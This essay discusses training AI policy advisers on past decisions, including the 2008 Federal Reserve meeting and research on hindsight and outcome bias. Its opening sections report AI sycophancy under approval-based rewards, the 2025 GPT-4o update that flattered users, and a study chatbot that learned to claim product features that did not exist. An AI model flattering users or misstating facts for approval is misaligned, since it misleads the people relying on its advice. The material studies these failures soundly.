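# Training AI advisers on past policy decisions whose outcomes are known

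## Why past decisions are considered as training material for advisers

An AI adviser is a language model that officials consult before making a decision, such as whether to close a border in an epidemic or defend a falling currency. One way to train such an adviser is to give it past decisions as exercises. The trainer picks a policy episode, which is a past crisis or policy decision with a documented choice and a known outcome, and turns it into a training case. Each training case consists of a dated briefing, the options, the later outcome and a rule for scoring the advice. The briefing should contain only the information set, which is everything the decision-makers could have known on the decision date, the day on which the adviser is supposed to be giving its advice. The model reads the briefing and recommends an option. The trainer then scores the recommendation using the rule and adjusts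 the model to make high-scoring advice more likely.

Armies and schools of government have long taught people from past cases. One reason to try the same with language models is that part of their current training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement.

### How a reward based on approval teaches agreement

A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict which words come next. At that point it can continue a memo but has no particular tendency to help the person who asked for one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company trains the model further on good answers written by people or by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated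 responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

Where no program can check an answer, developers use human raters, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. The reward therefore reflects whatever raters systematically favour, including agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues examined comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.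 This produces sycophancy, the researchers' term for a model's habit of affirming what the user believes even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias of this kind grows. In the idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer is the old probability multiplied by a weight that rises with the reward:

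new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward higher-reward answers. Suppose that before this stage a model endorses a user's mistaken belief in half its answers and corrects it in the other half, and that endorsement receives one more point of reward. With β = 1, endorsement gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of correction, and its share rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 2, it rises to 88%. If the model had endorsed the belief in only 2% of its answers, the same one-point gap at β = 1 would raise that to about 5%. Training therefore changes the answers most when the model is undecided to begin with. Shapira and colleagues define the failure for false beliefs, and much policy advice concerns beliefs that are merely doubtful, so applying the result to policy advice takes some extrapolation. But policy questions are very often ones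 that a model could answer either way.

Suppose a head of government has half decided on a blockade and words his question to favor it. An answer that endorses the blockade gets a good rating that afternoon. Nobody will know for a year or more whether the blockade worked, and by then the rating will already have been used to train the model.

A similar problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that included, among other changes, an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's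 behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. Their approval was unlikely to reveal the fault, because the fault lay in behaviour that pleased users.

How often current models are sycophantic depends on the subject. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic on conversations in which people asked its Claude model for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures do not cover advice to governments.

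### Scoring the advice by what happened later

An approval reward depends on what someone thinks of the advice when they read it, so an adviser can raise it by making the advice sound more appealing. An outcome reward avoids this problem because it depends on what happened after the decision, which appealing wording can't change.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on shopping advice. Customers wanted a specific feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see the table of product features. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. The other version learned from ratings given after the rater had seen how the purchase turned out. The researchers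 then tested both versions with 200 human participants. Right after the conversation, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.74 for the first version and 3.69 for the second. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, it was 2.65 for the first and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

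The result supports the general idea more than it supports any use in government. During training, a language model simulated both the customers and the outcomes. A customer can find out within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution, but sanctions, treaties and rescue packages take years to show their effects. Training also needs many examples. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each of their small advisory tasks. Waiting for the outcomes of enough new policy decisions would therefore take a very long time.

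Past decisions are attractive as training material mainly because their real outcomes are already available, so there is no need to simulate them or wait for them. But most well-documented decisions were made long before a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, so the model has usually been trained on accounts of what happened next. This can lead to hindsight leakage, which is any influence of events after the decision date on the advice, the briefing or the score.

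### What happened, what caused it, and whether the choice was good

Scoring advice by the outcome conflates three questions: what happened, whether the choice caused it, and whether the choice was good given what the decision-maker knew.

In an invented case, a reservoir is nearly full, and forecasters put the chance of a severe storm this week at 30%. If the minister releases water now, the town below is safe, but farmers lose irrigation worth 40 million. If she keeps the water and the storm comes, the town floods at a cost of 500 million. She keeps the water, and the storm turns away. The town stays dry and the farmers keep their irrigation.

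It is easy to establish that there was no flood and the harvest was good. Working out what her choice caused requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had she released the water. The town would have stayed just as dry and the farmers would have been 40 million poorer, so her choice saved the irrigation water and did nothing for the town. But the expected flood damage from keeping the water was 0.3 × 500 = 150 million, against a certain loss of 40 million from releasing it. On those figures she made a poor choice and was lucky, and a reward based only on the outcome would teach an adviser to copy her.

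The three answers need different kinds of evidence. Records usually settle the first. The second needs an argument or a model of how the world works, because nobody observed the counterfactual, and in a real crisis the alternative is seldom as easy to trace as in the reservoir case. The third requires the information set and a view of what mattered, and historians often disagree about this answer long after the facts are known. Here, "verdict" means their judgment of whether a choice was good, as distinct from its outcome.

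Only the first question has a simple and widely used scoring rule, and it applies to forecasts. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecasters' 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and would have scored (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 had the storm struck. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This matters for an adviser to powerful people, because shading a forecast to suit the minister makes the expected score worse. However, the 0.09 measures only the storm forecast, not whether the minister should have kept the water. A model trained on Brier scores alone would learn to forecast,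 which is one part of advising.

### How officials and officers learn from cases

People have long taught with past cases whose outcomes are known. The best-known method for officials comes from *Thinking in time* (1986) by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, which examines American decisions such as those in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the swine flu scare of 1976. Neustadt and May taught at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, and they worried that leaders who were short of time would seize on a striking historical parallel and act on it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes their "mini-methods" as a way of slowing the "plunge toward action". Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) gives the core of the method as five questions: what is known about the situation, what is unclear, what is presumed, how it resembles past events,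 and how it differs from them.

An outline by NASA's history office puts the steps in order. Staff first define the concerns and where they came from, then define the decision-makers' objectives, separate what is known from what is unclear or presumed, and list the feasible courses of action. They test analogies only after these steps. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's notes on the book, adds several techniques that would suit a forecaster: drawing a timeline, asking what odds you would quote if you had to bet on a presumption, and asking what new information would change your mind.

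The Soviet brigade affair illustrates the method. In the summer of 1979, American intelligence reported a brigade of Soviet troops in Cuba, and the resulting uproar endangered an arms control treaty then before the Senate. Officials knew the brigade was there, but its arrival date was unclear. They presumed that it had arrived recently and that its arrival was therefore a provocation. The unit had almost certainly been there since 1962, and the intelligence agencies had forgotten it. A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books argued that the administration could have avoided the episode if anyone senior had asked when the unit arrived. The reviewer also blamed the administration for killing the treaty, but that causal claim is harder to establish because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

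Students who study past decisions in class know the outcomes, and their teachers make use of that knowledge. In their course syllabus, *Reasoning from History*, May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996) assigned original government documents and a three-page paper on who should bear responsibility for the killing of South Vietnamese president Ngo Dinh Diem in a 1963 coup. They then asked students to reflect on why the question mattered so much to the American officials involved.

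Armies have a similar tradition, the staff ride, which combines systematic study of a campaign with a visit to the ground where it took place. *The Staff Ride* (Knight and Robertson, 2020), the US Army's guide, traces the practice to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who sent his officers to old battlefields with the plans of the commanders who had fought there. The first American programme took twelve officers to Tennessee in 1906 to study the Atlanta campaign of 1864. A staff ride has three phases: preliminary study, the field visit, and a closing discussion that connects the two. Throughout, participants establish the facts, then work out cause and effect, and then consider what these mean for their own work.

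The guide puts considerable emphasis on limiting hindsight. It warns instructors against the "blame game" of ruling decisions right or wrong, and has them ask what the commander believed and assumed, and what pressures he faced. If every student finds fault with Custer at the Little Bighorn, the instructor should argue Custer's side. In a variant called decision gaming, students receive a scenario without the historical commander's name and write their own orders. One example puts the student in command of the Union army on the first evening of Gettysburg and adds 12,600 reinforcements that the real army did not have, so that students can't get the answer by remembering the battle. Students compare their plans with the historical ones only at the end.

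The pupil should learn a way of working from past cases. An officer who studies Gettysburg already knows that Lee lost, but noticing how little the Union commander knew that evening, and which assumptions his decision depended on most, may help the officer handle the next uncertain report better. Whether such teaching improves later decisions is a separate, empirical question. Neustadt and May surveyed former students, who named the study of organisations' histories as the most useful of the methods, but that survey also measured approval rather than later decisions.

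Traditional methods for training people to make decisions don't supply a ready-made reward for training AI advisers. The Prussian war games graded officers against an approved solution. The US Army War College dropped the single solution and evaluated students through discussion, which works because an instructor can tell whether a student is reasoning or reciting. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer and strengthens whatever scores well. It will therefore reward recall if recalling what happened next is the easiest way to get a high score.

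## How an episode is turned into a training case

A training case consists of something for the model to read, a question for it to answer and a rule for marking the answer. To build one from archival papers, a trainer chooses the decision date, assembles the information set, writes the briefing, lists the options, fixes the period over which outcomes count, and writes the scoring rule. The trainer knows how the episode ended, and that knowledge can leak into the case at every step.

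The meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on 16 September 2008 is a good episode to work through. The committee is the part of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, that sets the target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy the day before the meeting. The committee voted unanimously to leave the target at 2%. By December it had cut the rate to essentially zero, as NPR (2014) recounted when the Fed published the transcripts. Economists still dispute whether holding in September was a mistake. Few decisions are better documented, so any difficulties in turning this one into a training case will usually be worse for others.

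### The decision date and the record

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, a test that takes simulated technology firms through past decades, supplies a notation that carries over to policy with small changes. Let W be the world's record of events, t the decision date and h the length of time over which outcomes count. Then:

admissible record: I = {every item w in W with date(w) < t}

outcome window: O = {every item w in W with t ≤ date(w) < t + h}

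briefing: B, a selection from I

In a fast-moving crisis, a calendar day is too coarse a unit for t. If t is the start of 16 September, the record leaves out what William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, told the committee that morning. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reprints the opening pages of the transcript, in which Dudley put the overnight rate for dollar loans between banks in London at 6.44%, more than three times the Fed's target. If t is the end of the day, the record includes the Fed's $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG, announced that evening. When the meeting began, Ben Bernanke, the chairman, could tell his colleagues only that concern about AIG was increasing. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) show that the meeting started at 8:30 in the morning and the decision was announced at 2:15 in the afternoon.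 So t belongs between those two times, just before the vote.

The trainer also has to decide how to date each document. The Fed released the minutes on 7 October 2008 and the transcript in February 2014. A rule based on publication would exclude both, although both contain things that the committee knew on the day. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) dates each set of minutes by its release because it studies how well a forecaster outside the Fed could have read the minutes. For an adviser who is supposed to be in the committee room, the trainer needs to date each piece of information from when somebody in the room could have known it.

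Even then, a paper written after the meeting needs care. The press release that accompanied the minutes, the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of Federal Open Market Committee, September 16, 2008* (2008), states that the description of economic and financial conditions rests solely on information available at the time. But the emphasis may still reflect later events, since the Fed released the minutes after three weeks of spreading panic and one day before an emergency rate cut. The minutes also contain the decision and the reasons for it, so a trainer who pastes them into a briefing gives the AI the committee's answer. Papers that the staff finished before the vote are safer, and there are two good ones. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), known inside the Fed as the Bluebook, is a 41-page staff paper dated 11 September that sets out the state of the markets and the committee's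 choices. The other is the set of slides from the meeting, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008).

Some of the data on the slides is older than their title suggests. Bank share prices run to 15 September, but the market's odds on the committee's decision stop at 11 September, before Lehman failed, and the survey of bond dealers dates from 8 September. The committee could have known the later prices, so they belong in the information set even where a slide omits them. The Fed may also have blacked out material in the Bluebook that it received in confidence, in which case the committee had information that a trainer cannot restore.

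The least obvious errors involve facts about the past that nobody had yet established. On 1 December 2008, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. When the Fed met in September 2008, the economy had been in recession for about nine months, but no one at the meeting could have cited that as an official finding. A briefing that opens "nine months into the recession" therefore breaks the rule, even though it describes only events before t. So date(w) has to be the day a fact became known, which can be long after the day it describes.

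### Statistics as they stood on the day

Economic statistics often raise this problem, because statistical offices publish early estimates and then revise them, sometimes for years. On 16 September the latest official estimate of American growth in the second quarter of 2008 was an annual rate of 3.3%. The Commerce Department lowered it to 2.8% ten days later and to 1.5% the following summer, and has revised it again since. The minutes describe second-quarter growth as "solid", which fits 3.3% better than 1.5%. A trainer who downloads today's series and cuts it off at September 2008 gets revised figures that weren't available then. The remedy is to use vintage data, meaning statistics as they stood on a given date.

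The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) how much data revisions can matter for advice. He calculated what the Taylor rule, a well-known formula for setting interest rates, would have recommended from 1987 to 1992, first with the figures the Fed's staff had at the time and then with the revised ones. The recommendations differed considerably. He also found that economists who used revised data to infer how the Fed had been making its decisions got a misleading picture, because the Fed didn't have those data when it made them.

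In its 1993 form the rule is:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − inflation goal) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain, and it is negative when output falls short. Economists can't observe it directly, and their estimates change when growth figures are revised. With inflation at 2.4%, a goal of 2% and output 1% short, the rule gives 2 + 2.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 4.1%. If later revisions show that output was 3% short, the same rule gives 3.1%, one percentage point lower for the same economy.

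The inputs in that example are illustrative, but the Federal Reserve's staff also gave the committee a figure of 4.1%. They reported that, for the last quarter of 2008, the 1993 rule gave a rate between 4.1% and 4.3%, depending on the inflation goal, and a 1999 variant gave 3.5% to 3.7%. A rule that adjusts the existing rate step by step gave 1.8% to 2.0%. The staff warned that the high prescriptions did not reflect the strain in financial markets or the weakness of housing. An adviser who read these numbers in September 2008 could still have reasonably argued for raising the rate, and a model given a briefing built on revised data might not be able to see that.

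Training on revised data also prepares the model poorly for use. An official who consults the adviser next year will have only first estimates, which a model trained on corrected figures will treat as more reliable than they are.

The necessary archives exist for the United States. The Philadelphia Fed keeps a collection of past vintages, and Arunkumar and colleagues show how to use it. They give their forecasting program exactly one vintage of eleven series at each of 150 monthly forecast dates from 2012 to 2024. Each forecast is dated the last day of the month so that every number in the vintage is already public. Jia (2026) built 258 monthly snapshots of the American economy on the same principle in *HindsightBench*. Few other countries have archives as extensive, and for wars and epidemics a trainer would often have to reconstruct the early counts from newspapers and cables.

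### How a briefing can give the ending away

The admissible record for September 2008 runs to thousands of pages, and a briefing has room for only a few, so somebody has to choose what goes in. Here are two short briefings for the same morning that use only facts from the Fed's own papers.

In one training case, Lehman has failed and AIG is in trouble. The federal funds rate touched 6% yesterday. Unemployment rose 0.4 percentage points in August, to 6.1%. Eleven banks have failed this year, and another 117 are on the regulator's list of problem banks. Investors are worried about Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings bank.

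In the other, the staff expect consumer prices to have risen at an annual rate of 5.5% this quarter, the fastest since 1990. Growth was solid in the spring. Mortgage rates have fallen since the government took over the housing lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The staff expect the economy to grow by 2% next year, and the central banks of Britain and the euro area have left their interest rates unchanged because inflation is too high.

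All the information in both briefings was available before the vote. A reader of the first would probably cut the rate, while a reader of the second might well raise it. Someone writing a briefing today, knowing that Washington Mutual failed nine days later and that inflation fell sharply, will tend to write one like the first without meaning to.

Ghosh calls this briefing-selection leakage. Every fact in B belongs to I, but the choice of facts depends on O. His example is a briefing for January 1990 that highlighted a 1989 proposal at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, for linking documents across computers. The proposal already existed, so the fact was admissible, but the likely reason to include it in a one-page summary of 1990 technology is that it later became the World Wide Web.

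The Fed's staff papers allow a direct test of whether hindsight has distorted a summary. Alongside their main forecast, the staff described several ways it might be wrong. In one scenario the public lost faith in low inflation, in another the financial system rebounded, and in a third the credit squeeze dragged on. Only the third resembles what happened. If a modern summary mentions only that scenario, each sentence is accurate, but the committee appears to have ignored a warning when it was facing several dangers.

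Hindsight in briefings does particular harm in training. If the briefings tend to mention the things that later mattered, a model can score well by treating whatever they dwell on as decisive. This habit fails in real use, because the officials writing the briefings don't know what comes next.

The simplest defence is to let people of the time make the selection. The Bluebook is a briefing that staff wrote for this decision without knowing the outcome, and the adviser should have to cope with its blind spots. It covers Lehman in a few sentences, among other troubled firms. But the Bluebook is also five days out of date for this episode, so a trainer has to add the weekend's news, which raises the selection problem again on a smaller scale.

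A mechanical rule can help there. Arunkumar and colleagues cut every set of Fed minutes to the opening 2,500 characters of two passages, one about the economic outlook and one about policy. Such a rule can't favour the passages that turned out to matter in a given year, though it will sometimes cut off the most important sentence. A trainer could do the same for the weekend by taking, say, the front-page stories of two named newspapers in the order they appeared. Arunkumar and colleagues also scored the documents with a simple list of phrases, but they don't count this method as free of hindsight, because whoever wrote the list knew how the Fed came to talk later.

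Ghosh recommends that one person or model write the briefing and another score the advice. In his runs a single judge did both, and wrote each new briefing with access to what happened in the following years. He also proposes a vocabulary check that flags terms first used after t. For 2008, the check would catch "the Great Recession" in its present sense, but it would miss a briefing that gives away the outcome by naming only the banks that later failed.

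Another check, which would measure the leak itself, is to give the briefing, with names and dates disguised, to readers who don't recognise the episode and ask them to forecast what happened next. If they do better than well-informed people of the time who had the whole record, the choice of what to include in the briefing probably reveals something about the outcome.

### The options on the table

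The adviser has to choose among things that the decision-makers could actually have done. For the interest rate, the Fed's staff wrote the list themselves, and they changed it over the weekend:

| Staff list dated | Alternative A | Alternative B | Alternative C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | hold at 2%, with less worry about inflation in the statement | hold at 2% | raise to 2.25% |
| 15 September | cut to 1.75% | hold at 2% | raise to 2.25% |

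A trainer who used only the Bluebook, the more natural source because it explains each alternative at length, would produce a case in which the adviser can't recommend a cut. The revised list of alternatives is in the slides. The opposite mistake is to add choices that nobody had proposed. The Fed cut the rate by half a point, to 1.5%, on 8 October, and a trainer may want to offer that option in the September case. The committee could legally have chosen it, but listing it would give the model a hint that a large cut was worth considering.

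The Bluebook also records what the staff expected the alternatives to do. They thought that holding with an almost unchanged statement would barely move markets, and that a rise would surprise investors, push share prices down and worsen the financial strains, perhaps significantly. These forecasts are worth keeping in the case file because informed people made them, without hindsight, about options that were not taken. The 11 September paper has no matching passage for a cut, since the staff had not yet listed one as an option.

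Besides setting interest rates, the committee dealt that day with a shortage of dollars at foreign banks. Members voted unanimously to let the Fed lend more dollars to foreign central banks through swap lines. Bernanke asked for an authorisation without a limit. A sensible adviser might therefore have recommended holding the rate and lending dollars abroad as fast as possible. If only the interest rate is scored, the adviser gets no credit for the advice on lending. Free-text answers would allow both recommendations, but a person or model would have to judge them, and choices from a fixed list are much easier to score.

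The vote was unanimous, but the people in the room had different concerns. In the transcript extracts that ForexLive published, Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed reminded colleagues that "we also have an inflation issue", while Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed doubted that unemployment would level off where the staff assumed. Neither man had a vote that day. According to the minutes, the voting members judged that the low rate already offset tight credit and falling house prices, and that holding it balanced the risk of weak growth against the risk of persistent inflation. Some added that they might have to respond if the financial strains made the outlook much worse. A trainer should leave all this out of the briefing and use it in scoring to show which considerations a well-informed adviser could have raised.

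### The period over which outcomes count

The same decision looks different after a day, a quarter and three years. At the next scheduled meeting, on 28 and 29 October, Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, told the committee "We expect a recession" (Federal Reserve, 2008). In September the staff had forecast that unemployment would average 6.25% in 2009, but it averaged 9.3%.

Economists generally think that a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect. A three-month window would therefore capture mostly things that were already under way on 16 September, while a five-year window would include many later actions by the Fed and Congress, including large-scale bond purchases and a stimulus law. No length is right for every purpose, but the trainer should set h by a general rule, such as one year for every interest-rate decision, before looking at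 particular cases. Otherwise it is easy to choose the end date that makes a decision look best or worst.

Data revisions affect outcomes as well as briefings. The first official estimate, in January 2009, had the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (Treasury & Risk, 2014) gives a revised figure of 8.3%. Suppose the adviser had put a 20% chance on a contraction faster than 5%. Its Brier score would be (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on the first estimate, but (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on the revised figure, because the contraction then exceeds 5%. Arunkumar and colleagues score their forecasts against the first release, so the target is fixed soon after the event and later changes of method don't affect it. The revised figure is better for judging how bad things really were. A training case can use either figure, as long as the scoring rule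 specifies which one in advance.

### The scoring rule

For a case like this one, the adviser could return a recommendation and probabilities for a few questions. The choice of questions can also leak information about the outcome. Hardly anyone in mid-September 2008 would have thought to ask, "Will the Fed cut its rate to zero by Christmas?" Forecasts made at the time are a good source of neutral questions, such as whether the result will be above or below the staff's central expectation. Since the staff had no reason to err in one direction, results should fall above and below their forecasts about equally often over many episodes, even if they didn't in 2008.

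This example uses three questions and invented probabilities. An adviser is asked whether unemployment will average more than 6.25% in 2009 (it did), whether the first estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2008 will be negative (it was), and whether consumer prices will be higher in December than in August (they were lower). An adviser who answered 60%, 40% and 80% scores 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, an average of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. In this example, a competent contemporary who relied on the official forecasts would have answered 50%, 20% and 90%, and scored 0.25, 0.64 and 0.81, an average of 0.57. The adviser does better than the contemporary by 0.18, and in an episode that surprised nearly everyone, this difference is more informative than the adviser's score alone.

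All three answers describe what happened when the Fed held its rate at 2%. The questions must therefore include that condition, or an adviser who recommends a cut will forecast the effects of a cut that never happened.

Scoring the recommendation is much harder. If the rule rewards agreement with the committee, the model learns to imitate officials, including their errors. If the rule rewards a cut because a disaster followed the hold, that is justified only if a quarter-point cut would have made a difference and the committee had reason to know it. A cautious first version would score the forecasts but not judge whether the recommendation was good. It would check only whether the recommendation follows from the forecasts and relies on facts in the briefing.

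### How many episodes there are, and which ones survive

The work described so far produces a single case, and training needs many. The best-known list of foreign-policy crises comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, which political scientists began in 1975. It covers about 500 international crises since 1918, or somewhat more than 1,000 entries if each state's part in each crisis is counted separately. The project records what set off the crisis, what was at stake, how the state responded and how the crisis ended. These records are useful for the outcome side of a case, but they don't include the dated papers needed to build a briefing.

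For the United States, many of those papers are in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary history, which has run to more than 450 volumes since 1861. The law calls for publication within 30 years of the events, but the department often takes longer. The volumes are carefully edited, but historians choose the documents decades later to explain the decisions that turned out to be important. Briefings drawn from them therefore contain leaked hindsight, even if the trainer adds none.

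*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) examined about two million State Department cables from the 1970s. It compared how important they seemed at the time, judging by markings such as urgency and secrecy, with whether the department's historians later chose them for the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The match was weak. Many cables that historians now value attracted little attention when officials sent them. Machine-learning models trained to pick out the historic cables found some of them, but missed a good number and flagged far too many others. Inclusion in the series is only a stand-in for historical importance, since editors also have to work around secrecy and limited space. Even so, the finding suggests that a briefing in which nearly every document turns out to matter is unlike what officials had to read at the time.

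Selection can also bias which episodes become training cases. The Fed's committee meets eight times a year, and the September 2008 meeting attracts attention because of what followed it. Suppose severe stress appears in the money markets on 20 decision dates, and a collapse follows on 2 of them. Historians write about both collapses but only one of the 18 quiet cases. A trainer who collects well-documented episodes therefore gets three cases, two of which end in collapse. The model learns to put the chance of collapse at 67%, when the true frequency is 10%. Its expected Brier score would be about 0.41, against 0.09 for an adviser that always predicted 10%. Even if each of the three cases were flawless, with vintage data and a neutral briefing, the model would still be badly miscalibrated.

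Including every decision a body made, remembered or not, largely avoids this problem. Central banks are unusually well suited to this approach. Arunkumar and colleagues collected all 221 statements and 208 sets of minutes that the Fed's rate-setting committee released from February 2000 to January 2026. The committee changed its rate on only 74 dates between 2000 and 2025, so the record also includes many decisions to leave it unchanged. The drawback is that meetings held close together share outcomes. A dozen cases from 2007 and 2008 all end in the same recession, so they provide far fewer than twelve independent lessons for training.

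Outside such bodies, the episodes that went well are the hardest to find. The crisis list includes a case only when a government saw a threat to its basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting, so it leaves out disputes that diplomats settled before that point. Records of near-misses often survive by accident. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, but the public learned of it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A bank regulator who arranges a merger in time has strong reasons to keep quiet about how close the bank came to failing. An adviser would benefit from studying decisions of that kind, but they seldom leave enough documentation for a training case.

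## What an outcome can and cannot say about the decision

Even the best-documented training case has only one outcome, and somebody has to decide how far it counts for or against the advice. Psychologists have measured two errors that can affect anyone who scores advice knowing the outcome. In hindsight bias, people see the outcome as more predictable than it was. In outcome bias, the outcome changes their opinion of the decision even when they know exactly what the odds were.

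### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a health-care journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to recognise, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that reported one of four possible endings as the true one, so most of these students learned an ending that never happened. All five groups then estimated how probable each ending had been in the light of the passage. For the Gurkha war, one set of students answered as follows:

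| Ending | Average estimate by students who knew no ending | Average estimate by students who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across four episodes. The reported ending gained probability in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

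The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter, and this is one way hindsight gets into a briefing. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.28 among students who knew no ending.

Telling people to disregard the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. In another version, 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an ending overshot by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of later work, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible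 effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

Some of the shift in the original experiment could be reasonable. Fischhoff pointed out that a judge who had seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, would be right to revise the odds after learning how a fifth ended. This doesn't justify the shift among students who were asked what an uninformed person would think, because that person wouldn't know the outcome.

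The finding is famous, but exact repetitions have given mixed results. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias, while FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists only three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. Chen and colleagues repeated the "ignore the ending" experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Across all their comparisons combined, the effect was only 0.12. The register also lists a failed attempt from 2024, but its summary is so similar that it may describe the same study. The bias has turned up in many other settings, so it would be rash to dismiss it, but its size for short passages about unfamiliar events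 is uncertain. A trainer can measure it by giving the ending to a random half of the scorers and comparing their scores with the others'.

Knowing an outcome can distort memory as well as judgment. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. This is a strong reason to prefer, for a training case, a forecast written before the decision to a memoir describing what everyone expected.

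### Outcome bias

A scorer could know the exact odds and still let the result influence their judgement of a decision. Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) by stating the odds in each story and varying only the outcome. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a man of 55 has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched stories, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said that outcomes should not count, although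 those seven had shown the bias too.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something the story left out. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 other students to rate choices in a set of simple gambles. They told the students that a fair roulette wheel decided each gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than the students did. In one gamble, a man turns down a certain $100 for an even chance of $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 3.0 when he won and −8.9 when he lost.

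The same experiment suggests that working out the counterfactual may not solve the problem, even when the answer is exact. When the man took the certain $100, the students also learned what the gamble would have paid. They rated his choice 18.1 when the gamble would have lost and 12.4 when it would have won, although he could not have known the result when he chose.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation story online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy their own earlier answer. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. The study used only one story. It also had no group that read the story without an ending, so it can't show whether success raises ratings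 or failure lowers them.

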